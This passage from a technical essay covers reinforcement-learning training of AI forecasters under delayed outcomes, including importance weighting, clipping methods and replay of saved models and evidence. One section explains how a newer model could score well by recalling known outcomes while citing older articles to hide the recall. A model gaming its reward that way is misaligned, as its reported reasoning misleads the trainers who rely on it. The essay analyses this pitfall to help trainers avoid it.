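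$$500 \times 4 \times 90 = 180{,}000$$

Han and colleagues could not retrieve an outcome at the scheduled time for 35.65% of their questions, which leaves about 322 usable questions a day. At 32 questions per update, the model gets about ten updates a day, so each rollout is about 900 updates old when its score arrives.

This assumes that every question takes exactly 90 days to resolve, that the same share of outcomes is missing after 90 days as after one, and that the trainers use each rollout once. The result depends heavily on the batch size. With 32 rollouts per update instead of 32 questions, there would be about 40 updates a day and a lag of 3,600 updates.

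The lag also takes time to build up. If the model has no other questions to learn from, it does not change for the first 90 days, so the first day's rollouts have no lag when their questions resolve. After that, the lag grows by about ten updates a day until it levels off at 900, roughly 180 days after the start. The rollouts are easy to store. At 10,000 tokens per rollout and eight bytes per token, the whole pool takes up about 14 gigabytes.

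Trainers who wait for each batch to resolve before starting the next learn much less in a year. With 500 questions per round, they make about 40 updates a year, compared with about 3,650 for continuous training at steady state. They could ask 45,000 questions on a single day, if that many good questions existed, but they would then have to train on them in either a few very large updates or about 900 ordinary ones. By the last ordinary update, the remaining rollouts would again be about 900 updates old.

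Li and colleagues split lag into updates made while the model is writing a rollout and updates made while the finished rollout waits in the pool. In training on mathematics problems, both can matter, and trainers can shorten the wait by discarding surplus rollouts. A forecaster may write for ten minutes and then wait 90 days for the outcome, so nearly all of its lag comes from waiting. Discarding rollouts would not shorten this wait, because the other questions would not resolve any sooner.

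Even small lags can slow learning. When Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using older rollouts slowed its early progress. The effect was clearest when rollouts could be up to eight updates old, the largest limit they tried. Within 300 updates, the run that used stale rollouts without filtering reached a best average of 36.3% on six tests, while a run that always used fresh ones reached 41.1%.

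Other methods have worked at longer lags. FlashREINFORCE remained stable for 6,000 updates at a lag of about four, and for 1,450 updates at a lag of about eight with a larger model. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports accuracy between 46.3% and 46.6% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, whether training refreshed the pool of rollouts every 8 updates or every 128. *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (2026) tested delays of up to 300 updates in runs of 1,000. At a delay of 30 updates, standard methods stalled at about ten times the error of the paper's own method.

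A lag of 900 updates is three times the longest of these delays. Extrapolating from them is hard because updates differ in size between experiments, and 900 small updates may move a model less than 100 large ones would. Trainers would have to measure the drift in their own run.

### Changes outside the model

A rollout can also go stale without any change to the model's weights. Suppose the trainers don't update the model from 1 March to 30 May but switch search engines in April. One March rollout did well because a particular query found the article about the coalition party. The model would still write that query with the same probability, so lag and drift are both zero. But if the new search engine doesn't return the article, rewarding the query would teach the model a habit that no longer works.

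Token probabilities can't show whether the model would be given the same text today, because they only measure how the old and new models would continue the stored text. The mix of questions can also change. A model that learned from election questions in the spring may be given mostly budget questions in the autumn.

The time-series agent that Hu and colleagues built uses statistical models that never change, but their accuracy rises and falls as trends shift and outside events intervene, so the agent keeps revising how much it relies on them. It also issues new forecasts before the old ones resolve. When an outcome arrives, the agent uses it to update its current settings, which may differ from the settings that produced the forecast.

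Changes in the world may also make old outcomes misleading. Suppose an election on 1 June gives the government a larger majority, and the share of bills that pass within 90 days rises from 30% to 60%. The first 90-day questions asked after the election resolve on 30 August. Until then, every outcome that arrives covers a period at least partly under the old parliament, so the rewards tend to pull the forecasts below 60%. Correcting for drift in the model's policy would not help, because the change is in the parliament.

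### When delay adds and when it multiplies

How much delay harms a learner depends on how stable the world is. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, measured this harm as regret, which is the total reward of the best fixed strategy in hindsight minus the learner's total reward. They found that delay adds to the bound on regret in a stable world and multiplies it when the world can change arbitrarily.

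When outcomes are independent draws from a distribution that never changes, late outcomes are as informative as prompt ones. Joulani and colleagues propose an algorithm that keeps a queue of outcomes for each possible prediction and feeds them to an ordinary learner as if there were no delay. If the queue for the learner's next prediction is empty, the algorithm repeats that prediction until an outcome arrives. Repeating poor predictions during the wait adds regret, but with a fixed maximum delay, the added regret stays below a fixed limit however long the learning continues.

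In the other case, Joulani and colleagues make no assumption about how outcomes arise. The best strategy might change every 91 days while feedback takes 90, so what a learner gets from each outcome is out of date almost as soon as it arrives. Their algorithm runs several copies of a learner and gives each prediction to a copy that is not waiting for an outcome. With one prediction a day and a 90-day delay, it needs 91 copies. Like the trainer who waits for every batch, each copy never learns from a stale prediction. However, it uses only one outcome in 91, and the copies do not share what they learn.

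If a learner's regret over $n$ predictions is at most $f(n)$ without delay, and at most $G$ outcomes are ever outstanding at once, the bound becomes

$$(G+1)\, f\!\left(\frac{n}{G+1}\right)$$

For a typical bound of $f(n) = \sqrt{n}$, this multiplies the regret by $\sqrt{G+1}$, or about 9.5 when 90 outcomes are outstanding. The table compares the bounds for one prediction a day, assuming two possible predictions, the worse of which loses one point each time in the stable world.

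| Days | No delay | 90-day delay, stable world | 90-day delay, arbitrary changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | 122 | 302 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 406 | 3,017 |

In the stable world, the delay accounts for most of the bound after 1,000 days but less than a quarter of it after 100,000. With arbitrary changes, the bound remains 9.5 times as high as it would be without the delay. These bounds are upper limits on regret, and Joulani and colleagues note that matching lower limits are known only for full information, where each outcome reveals what every possible prediction would have scored. A forecaster has full information about its final probability, because anyone can calculate what 0.10 or 0.60 would have scored, but not about its searches, because the outcome does not show what a different query would have found.

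Forecasting real events probably falls between the two cases, with stable periods interrupted by changes such as the election. Questions with a deadline also tend to resolve yes sooner than no, which violates the assumption, behind the result for a stable world, that delays are independent of outcomes. Trainers could hold back every outcome until the question's scheduled closing date, which would remove this dependence but lengthen the average delay.

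*When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) simulates the stable case with a contextual bandit, a program that chooses one of several actions for each person and sees the reward only for the action it chose. The program had to match five marketing messages to five groups of users. The right message got a response 40% of the time and the others 15%. Rewards arrived after 0, 7 or 14 days. The program learned nothing until the first rewards arrived, so its learning curve shifted later by the length of the delay. With the 14-day delay, it had not converged when the 60-day window ended.

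A learning curve that moves later without changing shape fits the idea that delay only adds to regret, so the failure at 14 days may mean only that the window was too short. The simulation kept response rates fixed, so it does not test what happens when old outcomes become misleading. Lee and colleagues also point out that more traffic does not shorten the wait for a slow outcome. Similarly, a forecaster that asked 5,000 questions a day instead of 500 would still wait 90 days for its first outcome.

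### Hard questions can look stale

Comparing the rewards of fresh and stale rollouts can mislead as a measure of the harm from staleness. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system in which several versions of a model produce rollouts at the same time. On mathematics problems, 58.9% of the rollouts from the current version were correct, compared with 55.6% of those from a version one step older. But rollouts in this system become stale by taking a long time to write, and the stale ones had a median length of 1,495 tokens, compared with 1,015 for the fresh ones. Harder problems tend to need longer answers, so the difference in accuracy may partly reflect harder problems rather than staleness.

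Hu, Liu and colleagues conclude that difficulty explains the whole gap. They sorted the problems into four levels of difficulty and found that fresh and stale rollouts differed by at most 0.62 percentage points within a level. But they defined difficulty by the pass rate of the same rollouts, so small differences within each level are almost guaranteed. If staleness had made the answers worse, it would have moved problems into harder levels, and the differences within each level would still have been small. The easiest level contains 46% of the fresh groups of rollouts and 40% of the stale ones, which could be because the stale groups had harder problems or because staleness made the answers worse.

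Li and colleagues provide better evidence that difficulty matters. They kept the policy fixed and still found that problems with lower accuracy tended to have staler rollouts, so changes in the model can't explain the pattern. Discarding the stalest rollouts can therefore remove the hardest problems from training.

DORA also argues that its model improved by only 0.113 percentage points per training step, so rollouts three versions old should be at most 0.34 points worse. For a lag of 900 versions, the same calculation gives more than 100 points, which rules nothing out. The quality of old rollouts also doesn't determine how well a model learns from them. In DORA's own training runs, progress was moderately slower with a limit of three versions than with a limit of one.

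The same confusion could easily arise in forecasting, where the resolution delay determines the lag. A question that resolves in 90 days is usually harder than one that resolves in a week, and its rollout is also much staler by the time the outcome arrives. Comparing their Brier scores would overstate the effect of staleness, because some of the gap comes from difficulty. A fairer test would be to train on the same 90-day questions at several lags.

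### Three ways to use a late outcome

When the bill's outcome arrives on 30 May, the trainers have the stored rollouts from 1 March and a model that may have changed a good deal since. They can respond in three ways:

1. **Update the current model on the old rollout.** This keeps a forecast that the model made before anyone knew the answer, and it needs no new searches or writing. But the text came from a different policy, perhaps 900 updates older, so the update may need correcting. Han and colleagues train on stored rollouts in this way, with a delay of only one day.
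2. **Regenerate the forecast with the current model.** The new rollouts have no lag, but the trainers must pay to produce them and must have saved the evidence that was available on 1 March. The current model may also search for documents that nobody saved, or it may have learned the outcome from its recent training.
3. **Return to the saved model.** The trainers load the weights from 1 March and update those. The rollout then matches the model that produced it, and the saved weights contain nothing learned since. But the result is an improved version of the March model, without the 900 updates that followed, and a trainer who forecasts every day would have about 90 such models waiting for outcomes. The trainers must then find a way to transfer what each one learns to the model they actually use.

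## Correcting updates made from old forecasts

The rollouts from 1 March are a different mix from what the current model would produce. Suppose the March model opened 80% of its rollouts with search query A and 20% with query B, while the current model would use each query half the time. An ordinary update on the March rollouts would mostly reflect what happened after query A.

Importance weighting corrects the mix by weighting each rollout's contribution to the update. The weight is the probability of the rollout's text under the current model divided by its probability under the original model. In the example, each rollout with A gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each rollout with B gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so both queries have a total weight of 5.

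### Deriving the correction

Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the March policy, $\pi_\theta$ the current one, $o$ a complete rollout and $A(o)$ its advantage. The trainers want the average update over rollouts from the current model:

$$\sum_o \pi_\theta(o)\,A(o)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o)$$

Multiplying and dividing each term by $\pi_{\text{old}}(o)$ leaves the sum unchanged:

$$\sum_o \pi_{\text{old}}(o)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(o)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o)}\,A(o)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o)$$

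This is now an average over rollouts from the March model, which the trainers have in storage. The fraction is the importance ratio, $w(o)$. Because the model writes one token at a time, the ratio for a rollout of $T$ tokens is the product of the ratios for its tokens:

$$w(o)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t, \qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_t)}$$

The search results in the rollout also have probabilities, but these cancel as long as both policies use the search engine as it was on 1 March. The weighted update therefore improves the forecasts that the current model would have made on that day. It does not correct for later changes to the search engine.

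The derivation requires that the March model could have written anything the current model might write. If the March model had never used query B, all ten rollouts would contain A, and we couldn't learn what B leads to by reweighting them. A language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability, but trainers often set the generating software to exclude the least likely tokens, which makes their probability zero.

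The trainers also need the probabilities that the March model gave to its tokens, recorded as it wrote them. Recomputing them later with the training software, even from the March weights, can give slightly different values, and small errors add up over a long rollout. If the recomputed log-probabilities were off by 0.001 per token in the same direction, the importance weight of a 2,000-token rollout would be wrong by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.

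A worse mistake is to recompute the old probabilities with the current model. In *Probe the Harness*, Pan (2026) describes making this mistake with verl, a widely used training library that has an option to recompute them. With one update per batch, both probabilities in the ratio then come from the same weights, so every ratio is exactly 1, however old the rollout is. The updates are therefore not corrected, and no error message appears.

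Pan trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems and refreshed the copy that generated the rollouts only every 96 updates. Accuracy peaked at 73% to 74% and then fell below 30% in all three runs. By the time of the refresh, the current model gave the stored tokens, on geometric average, less than a thousandth of their original probability. Every ratio in the update was still 1 because it wasn't calculated from the probabilities recorded with the rollouts. When Pan used the recorded probabilities and capped the weights, accuracy ended between 76% and 79%.

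### How a few rollouts come to dominate

Even with the right probabilities, multiplying thousands of ratios makes the weights very uneven. Suppose each token's log-ratio, $\log \rho_t$, has a standard deviation of 0.05, so that a typical token's probability has changed by about 5%. If the tokens change independently, their variances add up, and a rollout of 2,000 tokens has a log-weight with a variance of

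$$2{,}000 \times 0.05^2 = 5$$

The standard deviation is then about 2.2. Two rollouts that differ by this much have weights that differ by a factor of nine.

The effective sample size measures the damage. For a batch of $B$ rollouts with weights $w_1, \dots, w_B$, it is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size is $B$ if all the weights are equal and 1 if one rollout has all the weight. If the weights are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal distribution, the effective sample size in a very large batch is about $e^{-v}$ times $B$, where $v$ is the variance of the log-weight. With $v = 5$, this fraction is about 0.7%, so 2,000 rollouts are equivalent to about 13 equally weighted ones. The 1 in 80 rollouts with the largest weights together carry about half of the total weight.

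The effective share depends heavily on both the length of the rollout and the size of the change:

| Tokens written by the model | Log-ratio s.d. 0.01 | Log-ratio s.d. 0.02 | Log-ratio s.d. 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 98% | 92% | 61% |
| 2,000 | 82% | 45% | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 1.8% | Almost zero |

The lognormal assumption is reasonable for a sum of many small, independent changes, but it is least accurate for the extreme weights, which matter most here. The assumption that the changes are independent is more doubtful. If the model has become more cautious in general, many of its word choices will have shifted together, which makes the weights even more uneven. A real batch of 2,000 may also have an effective sample size well above 13, because the largest weights are too rare to appear in most batches. The higher number doesn't make the update better, since the batch lacks the rollouts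 that should have counted most.

For a forecaster, this loss of effective samples adds to the noise from luck in each outcome. Distinguishing a correct forecast of 0.8 from a forecast of 0.6 took about 64 questions. If only 0.7% of the sample is effective, and the weights are unrelated to the rewards, the same distinction takes about 9,500 questions.

In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with rollouts up to ten updates old. The effective sample size fell first, then the current model's probabilities moved rapidly away from those of the model that generated the rollouts, and then training collapsed, with a sharp drop in accuracy.

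### Less variance in exchange for bias

The simplest remedy is to cap the weights. Huang and colleagues found that a cap of 8 on the weight of a whole rollout delayed collapse longer than any other form of capping or filtering they tried. In the lognormal example, this cap raises the effective share from 0.7% to 14%, or from 13 rollouts to about 280. It also removes 41% of the total weight, all of it from rollouts that have become much more likely since March. Those rollouts reflect what the model has learned since then, so capping biases the update towards the March model's behaviour, and adding more rollouts does not reduce this bias.

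Most training on language models instead weights each token by its own ratio, $\rho_t$, and ignores the rest of the product. The exact weight for a token's contribution has three parts:

$$w(o)=\Big(\prod_{j<t}\rho_j\Big)\times\rho_t\times\Big(\prod_{j>t}\rho_j\Big)$$

The product over earlier tokens adjusts for how likely the current model is to reach this point in the text. The product over later tokens adjusts for how likely it is to continue as the old model did. Token-level weighting keeps only the current token's factor, which avoids the huge variance but omits both adjustments.

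GRPO also usually clips the token ratios. With the standard range of 0.8 to 1.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. This keeps the model from moving too far in a direction it has already moved. In the example, where the standard deviation is 0.05, clipping would affect fewer than one token in 7,000, even though the exact weights make the batch almost useless.

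One could also use the geometric mean of a rollout's token ratios, as a method called GSPO does. In the example, that mean would hardly vary between rollouts, so it would be stable but correct very little.

### Keeping the informative tokens

Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026) tested how much this lost exactness matters in *Prosperity Before Collapse*, using a design that closely resembles a forecaster's delay. They stored each rollout, made 256 to 259 further updates (the number varied because each training step contained four) and then used the rollout once. Six models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters scored 2.6 to 10.6 percentage points lower on mathematics tests when trained with ordinary GRPO on these old rollouts than on fresh ones.

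Without clipping, the model at first learned much faster from the old rollouts, sometimes as fast as from fresh ones, and then collapsed. The old rollouts therefore still contained useful information, which clipping had suppressed. An analysis of 90 million tokens found that the tokens whose ratios were furthest from 1, and so most likely to be clipped, tended to be those where the model had been most uncertain what to write next. Many of the commonly clipped tokens were words such as "First", "Thus" and "verify", which begin or connect steps in the reasoning.

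M2PO removes fewer tokens than clipping does. It calculates the average of $(\log \rho_t)^2$ over the tokens that clipping could affect, and removes those with the largest values until the average is at most 0.04. On the 32-billion-parameter model, this reduced the share of removed tokens from 1.22% to 0.06%. With rollouts at least 256 updates old, M2PO's scores ranged from 0.5 points below to 3.6 points above those of GRPO with fresh rollouts.

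These results support the claim that a model can learn well from rollouts 256 updates old, at least in mathematics and in one programming test. They don't show that the age of the rollouts doesn't hurt learning, because the baseline with fresh rollouts used GRPO's ordinary clipping, and M2PO might have beaten that baseline if it had used fresh rollouts too. Zheng and colleagues also chose each run's best checkpoint using the same tests on which they report its scores, which raises the scores and can hide a later decline.

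M2PO works because it avoids using the exact weights, not because it solves their variance problem. Its limit of 0.04 allows a typical log-ratio of 0.2, four times the figure in the example above, and at that level the exact weights for a 2,000-token rollout would be useless. M2PO's success suggests that mathematics training can tolerate a large bias in the update.

### Tokens that cause collapse

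In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) looked for the cause of the collapse. They generated a large set of rollouts and made 1,024 updates on it before generating the next, so a rollout could be up to 1,023 updates old. With the standard clipping range, a 7-billion-parameter model improved slowly and levelled off. With a range of 0 to 5, it learned well at first and then collapsed.

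Before the collapse, the current model's probabilities for tokens with negative advantages fell sharply, because the updates kept reducing the probability of text that the model had already almost stopped writing. *BAPO*, by Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), likewise reports that samples with negative advantages dominate the update when training uses old rollouts.

Tian and colleagues then marked the first token in each negative-advantage rollout whose ratio was below a threshold such as 0.0001. Removing only the tokens below the threshold from the update did not prevent the collapse. Removing the rest of the tokens after the marked one prevented it, even when the tokens below the threshold stayed in.

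This happens because token-level weighting leaves out the product of the earlier tokens' ratios. The current model would almost never reach the text after a token with a ratio of 0.0001, so the exact weight for everything after it would usually be close to zero. But the later tokens may have ratios near 1, in which case token-level weighting still updates them at nearly full strength.

Their method, μ-GRPO, uses the wide clipping range and discards any negative-advantage rollout that contains such a token. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on five mathematics tests and includes an independent test of M2PO at a much greater lag than in the original experiments.

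| Model | GRPO, lag up to 3 | GRPO, lag up to 1,023 | M2PO, lag up to 1,023 | μ-GRPO, lag up to 1,023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.6 | 18.3 | 21.4 | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3 | 41.8 | 46.8 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.5 | 25.5 | 28.1 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.3 | 41.2 | 50.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1 | 60.2 | 67.8 | 68.6 |

Both methods recover most or all of the loss. The lag averages only about 512 updates, though, because it returns to zero with each new set of rollouts. A forecaster with a steady lag of 900 updates never trains on fresh rollouts. When Tian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 4,096 updates on rollouts from the initial model alone, it scored 45.7%, compared with 48.0% when they generated new rollouts every 1,024 updates.

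They also tested how to divide a fixed set of rollouts into updates. Batches of 32 questions gave 44.2% and batches of 256 gave 41.9%, even though the smaller batches made the last rollouts about 1,250 updates old instead of about 150. Trainers who receive thousands of outcomes on one day may therefore do better with many ordinary updates than with a few very large ones.

Huang and colleagues took a different approach with VCPO. They keep a capped weight for the whole rollout and make smaller updates when the effective sample is small. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is multiplied by

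$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{effective share now}}{\text{effective share with fresh rollouts}}}$$

If the effective share fell from nearly 100% to 0.7%, the learning rate would fall to about 8% of its normal value. VCPO also replaces the group's mean reward with an average that counts rollouts with large weights and large gradients more heavily, which reduces the variance further.

On school mathematics problems at a lag of 12, most of the tested methods collapsed, while VCPO matched training on fresh rollouts. On competition mathematics at a lag of 10, VCPO reached 71.6% with about 30% less computing time than training on fresh rollouts, which reached 72.0%. In a separate test, training remained stable at a lag of 128. The test closest to the work of a forecaster that searches had long rollouts and several tool calls, but used a lag of only 2. Training with capped weights alone still collapsed in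 that test, while VCPO scored 27.8% and training on fresh rollouts scored 26.7%.

### When the old model wrote the rest of the rollout

The missing product over later tokens causes a different error. Suppose a March rollout found the article about the coalition party's support, misread it and gave the bill only a 0.2 probability of passing. The bill passed, so the rollout has a negative advantage. If the current model would read the article correctly, the search was good, but a token-level update still discourages it because of the earlier misreading.

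*COPC* (Hu, Zhou et al., 2026) calls this problem advantage staleness. It can arise even when the only reward is one final score and no separate network estimates rewards. It affects the early parts of a rollout, such as the searches, because much of the text that determines their reward comes later. It does not affect the last token of the final probability, because nothing comes after that token and a forecast of 0.30 gets the same Brier score whichever model wrote it.

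A related problem affects some training methods that use a critic, a second network that estimates the expected reward from each point in a rollout. *BRACE* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves that a critic trained on old rollouts learns to estimate the old model's expected reward, even if the only reward comes at the end. In the paper's measurements, the error was largest near the start of a rollout and shrank towards the end.

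GRPO has no critic that could go stale, but its group mean comes from old rollouts and estimates the reward that the March model would usually get. This alone does not bias an exactly weighted update, because subtracting the same constant from every reward leaves the average update unchanged. A critic's estimate also causes no bias if it depends only on the text before a token. It can cause bias when the method also uses it to judge what comes after the token, as BRACE and COPC do.

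Both methods limit the ratios they use to correct these estimates. BRACE applies the ratios of at most the next 100 tokens and uses the actual reward for the rest. COPC clips the ratio at each step of the calculation and removes tokens with extreme ratios from the update. Hu, Zhou and colleagues show that COPC's two corrections interact, so trainers should tune them together. In their tests, a stricter setting for one tended to work best with a looser setting for the other.

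BRACE had the best result on 13 of 16 measures across two search tasks and two mathematics tasks, with lags between 5 and 13. On the harder search task, a 30-billion-parameter model trained with BRACE scored 0.269, compared with 0.245 for the best alternative. Greater lags still reduced its performance. In one set of runs, it scored 0.39 at a lag limit of 5, 0.35 at 10, and about 0.30 from 15 to 50. COPC beat the strongest alternative by 2.03 points on mathematics with tools and by 2.77 points on search, and it kept its gains at a lag of 64. To use either method, trainers of a GRPO forecaster would have to add a critic, which would also have to learn from late outcomes.

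### Clipping when the outcome is partly luck

None of these experiments trained a forecaster. A good forecast can have a negative advantage because an unlikely event occurred, whereas a wrong answer to a mathematics problem is wrong every time. This difference matters because both standard clipping and μ-GRPO treat positive and negative advantages differently.

Take the two forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8 again, and suppose the true chance is 0.8. The 0.8 rollout has an advantage of +0.06 if the event occurs and −0.14 if it does not, so its average advantage is +0.02. Suppose the current model has already learned to favour this forecast, and the token that states it is now 1.5 times as likely as in March. If the event occurs, clipping removes the token from the update because its ratio is above 1.2. If the event doesn't occur, clipping leaves the token in. Its average contribution, including the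 ratio, is then

$$0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 1.5 \times (-0.14) = -0.042$$

Without clipping, the update would be $1.5 \times 0.02 = +0.03$. Clipping therefore makes the update move the model away from the correct forecast. M2PO removes tokens on the same side as clipping, so it can cause the same error, though on far fewer tokens.

μ-GRPO can cause the opposite error. If the true chance is 0.6, the 0.8 rollout should have an average advantage of −0.02. But suppose the rollout contains a token that the current model would almost never write. μ-GRPO would discard the rollout when the event did not occur and keep it when the event did. Leaving the ratios aside, its average contribution would be $0.6 \times 0.06 = +0.036$, which rewards an overconfident forecast.

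Capping the weight regardless of the advantage's sign avoids both errors, because the same weight then multiplies +0.06 and −0.14 and the average keeps its sign. This is a reason to prefer VCPO's capped weights for forecasting, even though M2PO and μ-GRPO have worked at greater lags in mathematics. How much the errors matter would depend on how often the affected tokens help determine the final probability, which could not be measured in the mathematics experiments.

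Those experiments also measured accuracy, not calibration. M2PO and μ-GRPO both kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which makes forecasters overconfident. A method could therefore match fresh training on a mathematics test and still produce poor probabilities.

### Age limits remove slow questions

Many training systems avoid these corrections by keeping rollouts in a replay buffer, a store from which the trainer draws its batches, and discarding any that exceed a maximum lag. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) cites several systems that set this limit by hand. Even Tian and colleagues capped the lag at about 1,024 updates when they generated rollouts and trained at the same time.

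In mathematics, a discarded rollout is easy to replace. With a 90-day delay and ten updates a day, a forecaster would lose its rollouts before their outcomes arrived under any limit below 900 updates:

| Maximum lag | Time before the system discards a rollout |
|---|---|
| 8 updates | Less than a day |
| 256 updates | 26 days |
| 1,024 updates | 102 days |

A short limit would also bias the model towards yes. Questions with a deadline tend to resolve yes sooner than no, so a limit of 256 updates would keep some of the rollouts whose questions resolved yes and discard almost all of those whose questions resolved no.

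Measuring a forecast's age from when its outcome arrives would avoid discarding forecasts before they resolve. However, a limit on measured drift could bring the bias back, because the model has usually had more time to drift when a question resolves later. Trainers could instead wait until each question's scheduled closing date, then apply the same limit to all rollouts with the same forecast and closing dates. Whether a rollout was kept would then not depend on how early the event happened.

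### Checking a comparison of methods

It is easy to get the wrong answer about which correction works best. Pan had set out to compare capped importance weights with a new method called SAN, which doesn't use the old model's probabilities. SAN came out ahead in both of the training programs that he used. On reviewing the code and logs, he found the recomputed probabilities described above and three other faults:

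- **Random seeds:** The script gave different random orders of the training questions to every method except the capped weights. The three runs with capped weights all used the same order.
- **Repeated data:** A queue that was meant to delay the rollouts used its first batch for 33 updates in a row. The logs showed the intended lag throughout.
- **Different formulas:** Two variants of SAN did not use the formula in the draft paper, so the comparison between them changed two things at once.

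After Pan corrected the faults, the two methods performed about equally well in verl. In the other program, SAN kept a lead of 7 to 10 points. The reward with capped weights had fallen to zero in all four runs with the faulty queue, but it reached 0.70 in both runs that used a new batch for every update.

The faulty queue is especially relevant to forecasting because only a few questions resolve in the first months, and trainers may be tempted to reuse those outcomes many times while they wait for more. Pan's result suggests this reuse could cause a collapse that looks like the effect of old rollouts. He recommends counting distinct batches as well as recording their age, and checking the ratios against the probabilities from the time of generation.

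Pan tested only one small model on one set of problems, mostly in runs of 100 updates. Training with his capped weights remained stable with rollouts up to 95 updates old, while training with capped weights in Huang and colleagues' experiments collapsed at a lag of 10 updates. Pan capped each token's weight at 2, Huang and colleagues capped the whole rollout's weight at 8, and the models, learning rates and lengths of training also differed. A lag that is safe in one setup may therefore be unsafe in another.

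Trainers could test these methods on forecasting without waiting 90 days by having a model forecast questions that have already resolved, storing the rollouts with their token probabilities, and withholding each reward for 900 updates. A second model would get the same questions and receive its rewards at once. Comparing the two models' Brier scores and calibration on later questions would show how much the delay worsens the forecasts and how much of that loss each correction recovers. The test would leave out changes in the world during those 90 days, but unlike the mathematics experiments, it would include the luck in real outcomes.

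## Replaying saved models and saved evidence

The model's forecast on 1 March does not affect whether the bill passes. Once the trainers know the outcome, they can use it to score any forecast of the bill, including one that nobody made at the time. Hu and colleagues rely on this independence when they score plans that their time-series agent stored but did not choose. It also allows regeneration, in which the trainers wait for the outcome and then ask the current model to forecast the old question again from saved evidence, without showing it the answer.

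Regeneration removes policy lag, because the model is trained on its rollouts the same day it generates them. The trainers didn't need to run the model on 1 March, as long as somebody saved the question and the evidence. They also avoid generating rollouts for questions that never get a usable outcome, which were more than a third of the questions in Han and colleagues' daily training.

The exception is a forecast that influences the event. Suppose a newspaper prints the model's forecast of 0.30 and the government responds by offering the small coalition party a concession. A regenerated forecast of 0.60 would then be scored against an outcome that the published 0.30 had helped cause. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replays world events only in cases where the forecaster can't significantly change what happens, because it would otherwise have to simulate the world that the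 forecaster's actions would have produced.

### When a newer model already knows the answer

Suppose that in September the trainers switch to a newer model whose training data runs to the end of June. The saved evidence stops at 1 March, but the model may have been trained on reports of the final vote. In three of four rollouts, the model reasons from the March evidence and forecasts 0.30. In the fourth, it recalls the vote and forecasts 0.99 if the bill passed or 0.01 if it failed. The table gives the advantages, with averages that assume the bill's true chance of passing, as of 1 March, was 0.30.

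| Rollout | Advantage if the bill passed | Advantage if it failed | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each forecast of 0.30 | −0.122 | −0.022 | −0.052 |
| The recalled answer | +0.367 | +0.067 | +0.157 |

Luck can make an honest forecast look good or bad, but recalling the outcome has a positive advantage whichever way the event turned out. It took about 64 questions to distinguish a correct forecast of 0.8 from one of 0.6, and by the same standard it takes about three to reinforce recall. The model could also use recall without mentioning the vote in its rollout, by citing the March articles and then giving a suspiciously high probability. Recall doesn't help with a question about next year, so the reward can rise while the model's live forecasts stay the same or get worse.

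Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) point out in *HINDCAST* that each new model's training data covers events that were still in the future for earlier models. Their environment blocks searches for documents from after the forecast date but can't remove what a model has already learned, so they tested only models older than the events.

### Returning to the model of 1 March

The trainers can avoid recall by going back to the model snapshot of 1 March, which can't contain the result because the vote had not happened yet. They can update that snapshot on its stored rollouts or have it write new ones from the saved evidence.

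Anyone who downloads an openly released model and trains it on later events follows the same procedure, with the developer's published file as the snapshot. In AlphaBet, Ye, Zhang and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, which came out on 28 July 2025. They trained it on questions with forecast dates from 1 August 2025 to 28 February 2026 and tested it on questions covering March to May 2026. The release date is a safer boundary than a developer's stated knowledge cutoff, because the released model can't have been trained on text written after that date. It also works for models with no stated cutoff.

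If no saved model has an early enough cutoff, trainers can build one from old text. Ye, Dineen and colleagues cite two such efforts: a set of models that Yan and colleagues trained on text divided by year, and a 13-billion-parameter "vintage" model from Levine and colleagues with a 1930 cutoff.

At 322 usable questions a day, waiting a year would provide about 117,000 questions, but the snapshot would then be a year old and could be well behind newer models. GLM-4.5-Air needed AlphaBet's training to reach 0.626 on AlphaBet's 230 test events. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5, a later model in the same family, scored 0.625 on the same events with no forecasting training. The comparison is approximate because the two papers penalise unusable answers differently, but changing the model improved the score about as much as the whole training run did. That gives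 trainers a strong reason to want to transfer the learning to a newer model.

### What to save on the day of the forecast

A later replay can only be as faithful as the record from 1 March.

| Item | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model weights | The trainers can't return to a model that predates the outcome. |
| Prompt, including the question's exact wording and resolution criteria | Somebody may reword the question later in a way that hints at the answer. |
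| Search tools, including the program that ranks the results | The same query returns different documents. |
| Documents that the rollout retrieved | The trainers can't reconstruct the text on which the forecast depended. |
| A wider archive of documents from before the forecast date | A new rollout with a different query finds nothing. |
| Sampling settings, such as the exclusion of unlikely tokens | The snapshot produces a different mix of rollouts. |
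| Token probabilities | The trainers can't calculate importance ratios for the stored rollouts. |

The trainers don't need every item for every method. To generate a new rollout with the current model, they need the archive but not the old weights or token probabilities. Updating on the stored rollout requires its exact text and token probabilities but no archive, because the model makes no new searches.

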